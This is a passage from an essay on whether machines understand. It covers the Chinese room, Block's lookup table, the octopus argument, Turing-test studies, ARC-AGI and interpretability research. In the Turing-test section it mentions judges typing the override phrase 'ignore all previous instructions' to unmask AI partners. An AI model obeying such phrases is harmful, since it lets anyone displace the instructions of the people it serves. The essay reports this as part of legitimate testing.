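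The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related difficulty. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. You would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words, and no listener could tell when that happened.

The other-minds reply is that we know other people understand only from their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. His answer leaves open how understanding could have evolved. Natural selection works on what creatures do, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding, and its existence would be hard to explain. A defender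 of Searle could reply that evolution had only living tissue to work with, and that in living tissue the behaviour and the understanding occur together.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound. Dennett called it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument", while Julian Baggini wrote that many people think it did lasting damage to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the disagreement to a missing definition. The main replies all concern who or what in the room understands, and none defines understanding.

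### Storms, sums and games of chess

Searle also points out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet and a simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and he asks why a simulation of understanding would actually understand anything. The answer depends on whether understanding is like storms and fires, in that simulating it doesn't produce the real thing.

| Process | What a computer simulation produces | Is it the real thing? |
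|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Figures for rain and wind | No, everyone stays dry |
| Digestion | A record of how food would break down | No, the food is still there |
| Photosynthesis | Quantities of sugar on a screen | No, there is no sugar |
| Adding two numbers | Their sum | Yes, on the ordinary view |
| A game of chess | Legal moves and a result | Yes, and the opponent can lose |
| Parsing a sentence | Its grammatical structure | Yes |

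Rain, digestion and photosynthesis involve particular substances, whereas addition, chess and parsing are patterns of steps for which the material hardly matters. Two chess players who have lost a bishop can use a salt shaker in its place and carry on with the same game. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, and he argues that a simulation of such a property has the property too. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example that a scale model of a scale model of the Statue of Liberty is still a scale model of the statue.

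A simulation's effects also matter. Rapaport notes that a simulated hurricane could be fatal to a simulated person living in the same program. We stay dry because the simulated water never leaves the computer, but people outside the computer can use a program's answers. If a program translates a contract correctly, a lawyer can use the translation regardless of what happened inside the program.

Searle doesn't accept that a calculator really calculates. He writes that a computer that prints 4 when somebody types 2 plus 2 has no idea that the figure means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* likewise describes weak AI as the view that a computer's calculation is "only as-if calculation". The philosopher Fred Dretske also thought that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them.

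Searle can consistently deny that a calculator really calculates, but this weakens the comparison with a simulated storm. Anyone can check that a simulated storm is dry, whatever their theory of the mind. But people will agree that a calculator isn't really calculating only if they already believe that calculation requires understanding and that the calculator has none. The storm therefore illustrates Searle's view but gives no independent reason to hold it.

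A simulation of functional understanding is the real thing, as a simulated chess game is a real game. If a program explains a proof, applies it to a new problem and finds a mistake in it, the explanation and the correction are as real as a checkmate. Intrinsic understanding might be more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing wind or rain. Searle compares this kind of understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, and if it depends on the brain's chemistry in the way they depend on theirs, no simulation will produce it. Functionalists think a thought, like a chess move, is what it is because of its place in a larger pattern.

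Research on the brain could eventually favour one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies of anaesthesia which suggest that people lose consciousness when the flow of information through parts of the brain breaks down. The functionalists' grouping would look better if consciousness depends on that flow at a fairly abstract level, and Searle's would if it depends on the chemistry of cells. The question is still open, and understanding may not require consciousness at all.

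*Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, an article in the magazine Skeptic, uses a similar distinction to cast doubt on human-level machines. Artificial light is real light, whereas artificial grass only resembles grass, and the article likens most AI so far to the grass. But a simulation can do a whole job without being the real thing, as artificial grass does on a football pitch.

### Block's lookup table

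The other-minds reply treats behaviour as the test of understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that no behaviour, however good, could prove understanding. He describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation of any fixed length, say an hour, just by looking up its replies.

Block imagines programmers listing every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. The judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence it shows belongs to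 the programmers.

Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A list of every possible opening line would use up all of them, at one atom per line. Most of those strings are nonsense, so Block considers a smaller count, based on an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are still (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

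Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could last. People speak about 200 words a minute, and each word carries roughly 5 bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. The number of different things a judge could say in t seconds is therefore about 2^(16.7t). Now suppose that a machine as big as the universe stores one bit in every Planck volume, a region far smaller than a proton. It would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, and it would run out of entries when

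t = log₂(5 × 10¹⁸³) / 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds.

Making the universe ten times older adds less than a second to the limit. Signals also can't travel faster than light, so most of that memory would be too far away to use in time, which cuts the limit to 27 seconds. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

Block anticipated this kind of objection. He was attacking a definition on which intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He also gives a practical example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence that he is clever.

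Shieber's calculation is reassuring for anyone who wants evidence rather than a definition. A judge who has questioned a machine freely for ten minutes can be sure that it isn't reading from a complete list of conversations, so something much more compact must be producing the answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes a similar point about Searle's room. A Chinese speaker can add 7,823 to 4,567, or any other pair of numbers, and no finite list of sums covers them all, so the man's rule book must include a method for adding.

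The same reasoning applies to language models. A few trillion weights can't hold a table of 10⁸⁰ entries, so a model that can handle free conversation must generalise in some way. It could still have memorised the answers to a particular exam, since published exams are short. Anyone testing for understanding therefore needs questions that don't appear in the training text.

Block describes another machine, which calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types exactly what you would have typed. He thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either, because it would be computing trajectories to mimic your philosophising. This is much less obvious than the same conclusion about the lookup table, because the machine's calculations would include a counterpart for every step of your reasoning. Anybody who accepts the brain-simulator reply will say that it reasons.

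### The octopus and the parrot

Programmers wrote Schank's restaurant outlines by hand, but nobody writes a rule book for a large language model. Critics have therefore moved the argument from the program to the training data. They argue that a model learns from the form of language, the marks on the page, which don't reveal what they stand for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this idea with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A system that defines its symbols only with other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. At some point the symbols have to connect to something outside language.

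In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computing, illustrated the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

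For a while A notices nothing. She describes a coconut catapult she has built, and the octopus replies with the sort of praise B would have sent. Then a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, and conclude that no system can learn this relation from form alone.

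The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, mostly about the costs and biases of large models. They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. In their account, readers supply the meaning because people look for an intention behind any fluent text. Searle had likewise argued that the apparent meaning of a computer's output is in the minds of its programmers and users.

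But Searle's man never gives a wrong answer, while the octopus fails as soon as it needs to know something about the world.

Recent writers have defended both kinds of argument. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who argue that language models don't understand because they lack grounding in experience of the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. They accept that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs. Their conclusion is about what the words mean, so a doctor can still act on a correct diagnosis from such a model.

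One reply to the octopus argument is that engineers no longer train models on form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training data contained something besides form. Current models also train on images, and on tasks where a program checks the result. When a model writes software and the tests fail, it gets information about what the code does as well as what code usually looks like. A critic could answer that images and test results also reach the model as numbers, like the camera signals in Searle's robot. But that answer replaces the octopus argument with Searle's, which doesn't predict that the system will fail.

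Another reply is that even plain text is connected to the world, because people who had seen bears wrote about them. Philosophers who locate meaning in causal links can say that a model's word "bear" refers to bears through those writers, much as most people can talk about quarks only because physicists know what quarks are. Others locate meaning in the connections between concepts, so on their view a system could have the concept of a kiwi by linking it to "bird", "flightless" and many other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies because they think neither deference to other speakers nor links between concepts can replace the missing intentions.

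The most important reply for performance is that predicting text well requires finding regularities that carry over to new passages. A language model can't store a response to every situation, for the reasons that rule out Block's machine. The octopus had only the messages of two islanders, which contained little or nothing about bears, while a language model is trained on survival manuals, physics textbooks and many accounts of people fending off animals.

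The only reliable way to predict the digits after the equals sign in a sum of two ten-digit numbers is to add them, because there are about 10²⁰ such pairs and all the text ever written contains only a tiny fraction of their sums. The same could be true of subjects where nobody can write down the rule, because the patterns in a text about bridges, for example, come partly from how bridges behave.

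This reasoning shows that perfect prediction of sums would require a method of adding, but training might find a method that works only for sums up to a certain length. People also leave a great deal unwritten, such as how hard to grip an egg, and a model gains little by learning what would never improve its predictions. Researchers have to examine the inner workings of models and experiment on them to find out which regularities the models have learned.

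Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals", and when it failed they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, a larger model trained only to predict text, came out in the same year as their paper and got nearly all two-digit additions right. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, find that models have solved several kinds of task that people once thought needed humanlike cognition, although other studies have found failures that show how differently models and people think.

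### What the arguments imply about dates

Searle's argument implies nothing about when human-level machines will arrive. It assumes a machine whose answers nobody can tell from a person's, so somebody who accepts every step can expect HLMI in 2035, in 2150 or never. Nor did Searle rule out machines with real understanding. He considered the reply that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers turn out to be needed. He did not object to this, but pointed out that it gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding.

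The argument about intentions also has no bearing on the forecast dates, because it allows the outputs to be as useful as anyone likes. Block's machine, which stores all its answers, has no bearing on them either. But there are too many answers to store for anyone to reach human level that way, so a forecast has to assume that some more compact method will work.

Arguments about grounding matter for the forecast dates when their supporters name something an ungrounded machine can't do. Harnad suggested that a machine might need sensory and motor abilities even to pass a long conversational test. If so, progress in language would depend on progress in robotics. So far it hasn't, since systems trained mainly on text hold long conversations while robots still lag. The weaker claim that machines need bodily experience for work such as nursing or plumbing is much more plausible. If true, it would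 delay HLMI and FAOL more than AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition excludes physical work.

The argument from form alone was used to predict failures, and the best-known specific prediction was wrong within a year. That doesn't refute every version of the argument. A sceptic can still name a task that requires contact with the world, describe the training that won't be enough for it, and say how long the failure will last. For example, she might predict that no model trained on text, images and code will be able to run a hospital ward by 2040. If she is right, that is a reason to forecast a later date for human-level machine intelligence. If a model does run the ward, she can still say, with Searle, that it understands nothing, but she can no longer use that to argue for a later date.

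## Testing a system for understanding

A sceptic who predicts that a machine without understanding will fail at some task needs a way to tell, when a machine succeeds, whether it understood the task or found a way round it. Teachers have the same trouble with pupils who learn answers by heart. A good test of functional understanding has five steps:

1. Choose a task that people can't do without understanding something.
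2. Rule out memorised answers, usually by writing new questions and keeping them secret.
3. Change the names, numbers and wording but keep the underlying problem.
4. Give the same questions to people under the same conditions.
5. Look inside the model for whatever produces its answers.

Researchers rarely manage all five, and arguments about a result often come down to a step that somebody skipped.

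### What judges learn from a conversation

In the imitation game that Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the pass mark given in many accounts, 70% after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

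*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on 1,023 games played by 284 people. In each game, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, judges picked it over the real person in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the same instructions. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa-3.1 won 38%.

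Longer chats helped the judges only a little, if at all. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller Finnish version. Judges identified their partner correctly in 17 of 36 games, got it wrong in 16 and couldn't decide in three. With so few games, the result is also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

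The problem is the first step, the choice of task. Most judges made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They tended to explain their choice by the writing style or how smoothly the chat went. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows a few hand-written rules, won 23% of its games, and OpenAI's GPT-4o won 21% when it wasn't given a character to play. GPT-4o can explain a proof and ELIZA can't, so a test that scores them about equally is measuring something other than understanding. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

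A harder conversation would be better evidence of understanding. Turing's sample questions included requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's games were the few who typed something strange, or tried a trick such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions. But a machine can fail that kind of questioning by showing more knowledge than a person would have, so the models in these games had to feign ignorance.

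### Winograd schemas and how they fell

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that a machine can't pass through charm. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words usually go together shouldn't help. A person gets it right by knowing how objects fit into containers.

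Guessing scores 50% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% on the original examples in 2018, and a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% a year later. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) record in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several systems had passed 90% by 2019, all of them large pre-trained models that engineers had trained further on similar problems. Marcus, who is usually quick to doubt such results, co-wrote the paper.

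RoBERTa could not hold a conversation or plan anything, and nobody thought it had human common sense. Some of the schemas were easier than Levesque intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed. A program can pick the tree because people remove trees and repair roofs. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that roughly one schema in seven could be solved by this kind of association. Machines can do some tasks without the common sense people need for them, so a good score is only a reason to investigate further.

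### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The ARC-AGI tests are designed mainly to rule out memorised answers. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the official scoring uses tasks that the developers of AI models have never seen. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format with harder rules. Its designers tried it on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per task.

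ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains that the player sees a 64 × 64 board of coloured cells, has a few keys to press, and gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They also made the private games different in kind from the published ones. The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

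S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Brute force therefore earns almost nothing.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
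| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Chollet and colleagues published the o3 score with the test, and the December figure comes from ARC Prize's review of 2025. The September scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, ARC Prize lists the 95.8% and 100% scores on its results page, and Zvi quotes its 70.3% for the standard setup.

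The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is open to some doubt, because the foundation suspects that companies' models had trained, by accident or design, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It cites a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours, although neither ARC nor the code appeared in the prompt. Such training could let a model do well on new puzzles because they closely resemble ones it has seen.

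ARC-AGI-3 removes part of that doubt, because a model can't prepare for a private game by studying the public ones. A company could still train its model on thousands of games of its own in the same style, and ARC Prize can't inspect the training data. But the model would then learn the skill of picking up unfamiliar games rather than memorize answers.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the adapted setup let an earlier model finish all six levels of a game on which no leading model had got past the first. Human players remember their recent thinking, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. ARC Prize holds that a real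 AGI should manage without these aids.

The human results are weaker than they sound. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of ten testers finished it. Many games had six or more finishers. The baseline for each level counts only the players who completed it. Against that baseline, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, compared with roughly $18 for a human tester who finished a game.

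Before the launch, the foundation expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it now says it was wrong. Astra wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand, used the shorthand to track the state of the board, and planned several moves ahead. Inferring an unstated rule and then using it on harder levels is a large part of functional understanding. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

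### The same problem in different clothes

ARC-AGI constantly needs new puzzles. Changing the surface details of old problems takes less work. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most of the two dozen or so models they tested did worse on the new versions, several of the smaller ones by a few percentage points or more. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and new versions.

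They then added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's score fell to about 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell to about 77%.

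Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, found that for most models the drop from changing names and numbers could be due to chance, and that the new versions tended to use bigger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The kiwi result is more robust, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people. Katherine Merseth's *How Old Is the Shepherd?* (1993) cites research in which three out of four schoolchildren, told the number of sheep and dogs in a flock and asked the shepherd's age, gave a number. Pupils learn that every figure in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on thousands of such problems could easily learn the same habit. It is still a failure of understanding, though one that schoolchildren share.

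*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from another Apple team, tested models on puzzles that were made longer while the rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models of early 2025 did well with a few discs but failed almost completely by ten, which takes 1,023 moves. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. Models also failed after a handful of moves on a river-crossing puzzle.

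Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river crossings the models failed had no solution. On the longest towers, a complete list of moves would not fit in the space the models had for an answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, the models he tried wrote a correct one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) then reran both puzzles. With solvable river crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, even when they could answer in short stages. These results support Lawsen on the river crossings, but the limit on answer length explains only part of the failure on the towers.

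Later that year Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the tower with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers at each step. Their result suggests that the collapse came largely from accumulated errors, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time per move completes 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. A person with a pencil would make mistakes too, and we wouldn't conclude that she had misunderstood the rules. The Apple study mainly tested how reliably models carry out a known method, which is a different ability from finding the method.

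*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test of understanding. We trust exams because a person who can explain a concept can generally use it. The researchers checked whether the same is true of machines, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples, write their own, or edit one to fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

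The paper's headline figure for recognising examples is 0.55 on a scale where coin-tossing is 1, which means the models answered wrongly about 27% of the time. They failed about 40% of the time when writing and editing examples. All seven models date from early 2025 or before. GPT-6 Astra regularly states the rules of a game and then wins by them, which suggests that the gap between stating rules and applying them has narrowed, at least where rules are exact. The method still matters for any new model, because a high exam score shows that a machine can do the job only if its mistakes resemble ours, and the mistakes of these seven models didn't.

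### Inside the network

Behaviour leaves several explanations open, so some researchers look at the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in Othello. Its training data was 20 million games, given only as lists of moves, without the board or the rules. About one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening move, out of four possible. Its predictions on the omitted games were still almost always legal.

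They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of every square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Because a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the model, the researchers also changed the internal numbers to turn a black disc white. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position. This shows that the model uses its internal board to choose a move.

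Anthropic did something similar with a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a group of internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also planned ahead when it wrote verse. After a line ending in "grab it", it chose "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

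In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the total and one for the last digit, and combining them to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model's actual method works on sums it has never seen, but its explanation had a different source. A machine's explanation of its work may therefore not show how it did the work. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

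The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planets until it predicted their orbits almost perfectly. If it had learned the physics, a little extra training should have let it work out the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The forces it predicted fitted no such law. The formula that best described them was nonsense, and a different sample of solar systems gave different nonsense.

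The network could predict orbits without anything like Newton's law, much as Kepler described them decades before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of this in Othello. Models that had learned the game sometimes reconstructed the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves. Training had kept the parts of the board needed for the predictions. This is roughly what one should expect, and it makes transfer the key test. A network trained only on orbits has little need to represent forces, while one trained on physics textbooks, code and checkable problems encounters the same law in many forms, so a single shortcut is less likely to work for all of them.

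Three kinds of evidence are hard to produce by imitation alone: success on a task with secret rules, success that continues when a problem's superficial details change, and an internal quantity that researchers can change to produce the correct change in the answer. A model can easily pass for a person in a chat or define a concept by imitation. It can also pass in one subject and fail in another, and the networks that played Othello and followed planets show how narrow the subject can be.

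### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In February 2026 a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist at UC San Diego put the evidence from behaviour together and drew the boldest conclusion from it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence, which they describe as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either. Johnson, in the university's summary, sets out their evidence in three tiers:

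- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

They hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that requiring the third would set a standard that most people don't meet. They base this on the other-minds reply to Searle, that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people.

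Several philosophers responded to the comment in the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noted that the definition is based on what people can do, yet the comment treats the demand for bodily skills as bias. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming and pursuing new goals. He thought the comment's reply, that an oracle could be intelligent without doing anything unprompted, was too hasty. *Turing cycles* challenges the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities and a machine can have some and lack others.

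Whether AI has reached human level depends largely on the definition. An olympiad medal and a good conversation are evidence that AI is "as able as an educated person at many mental tasks", a milestone that about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it had already passed. They don't show that AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires beating strong professionals at nearly all their desk work. Agents that fail most freelance projects don't meet that definition.

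Other critics doubt that behaviour is the right evidence. Tim Maudlin raised a version of Block's lookup table, which Shieber's calculation rules out for any real machine. He also argued that we infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know they are built like us. If you knew that a shop was full of convincing wax fruit, you would stop trusting a quick look at an apple, and knowing how a computer came to talk should make us similarly careful. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a case that calls for such care. Language models rating the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts as people, but the models stayed confident when thin evidence made people hold back.

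That justifies the later steps of the procedure, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that people's minds are still mysterious, whereas engineers know that a language model works by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this explains the model's behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But token prediction is what training rewards, and knowing that doesn't tell us how a particular network gets from Dallas to Austin, which turned out to involve Texas. And if neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says by the firing of neurons, Vannacci's standard would imply that people don't understand anything either, which we would hardly accept.

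The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls this argument the mimicry trap. The critic accepts that the performance is good but calls it imitation, so that it can't count as evidence of understanding. One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved poet whose eighteenth-century readers dismissed her work as imitation. The comparison suggests that critics should say what result would change their minds. It doesn't show that machines understand, since some performances, such as ELIZA's, really are imitation.

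In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that no test result would show that a computer understands. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know that Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Like Searle, Feser thinks that a computer responds only to the form of symbols, so better training only improves the illusion. The analogy relies on that premise. We already know that sleight of hand can't produce magic, but the dispute is about whether processing symbols can produce understanding.

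Feser is nevertheless right that the tests can't settle whether a system understands. Each of them, including the work on model internals, shows what a system does or which part of it causes what. Suppose researchers traced every step of a system's reasoning about a bridge and found that everything it said relied on a correct model of loads and forces. A functionalist would say that this is what understanding a bridge consists of. Feser could accept every measurement, agree with the functionalist about whether the bridge will stand, and still reply that the system grasps nothing.

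## Weighing the argument that machines cannot originate ideas

The older objection that machines can't originate ideas can be tested, unlike Feser's. It dates to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, and added long notes of her own.

The notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints Note G, in which Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis but couldn't anticipate a mathematical truth.

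She was describing one machine and the work planned for it. In another note, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she gives the engine's main purpose as putting numbers into formulas that mathematicians already knew. She left open whether a different machine might learn. She also expected the engine to help people find new ideas. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she predicts that it would influence science indirectly, because mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulas to suit the engine and this would change how they saw many subjects.

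### Hartree's reading and Turing's replies

In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out that Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself" or learn through something like a conditioned reflex. He called it an exciting question whether this was possible in principle. Turing (1950) quoted Hartree with approval and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate ideas, then in a sense the Analytical Engine could have done so too, though Lovelace had no reason to suspect it.

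Turing then considered two stronger claims. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed" planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed what they would do instead of working it out.

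That kind of surprise is weak evidence, since things that can't originate ideas, such as burst pipes, also surprise people. Turing's explanation of why the claim seems plausible is more useful. He argued that people assume anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, and so conclude that a machine that works out consequences adds nothing. Yet mathematicians have known the rules of arithmetic for thousands of years and still don't know most of what follows from them.

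Turing also proposed a machine to which the objection hardly applies. He estimated that writing a program for the imitation game by hand would take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know little about what happened inside it. Engineers now train language models in roughly this way. They know how to order a network to learn from text, but nobody could have written the orders that make it compose a sonnet.

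Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In most minds, an idea produces on average less than one further idea, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. He left open whether engineers could make a machine that responds to ideas as those few minds do.

### Four meanings of "originate"

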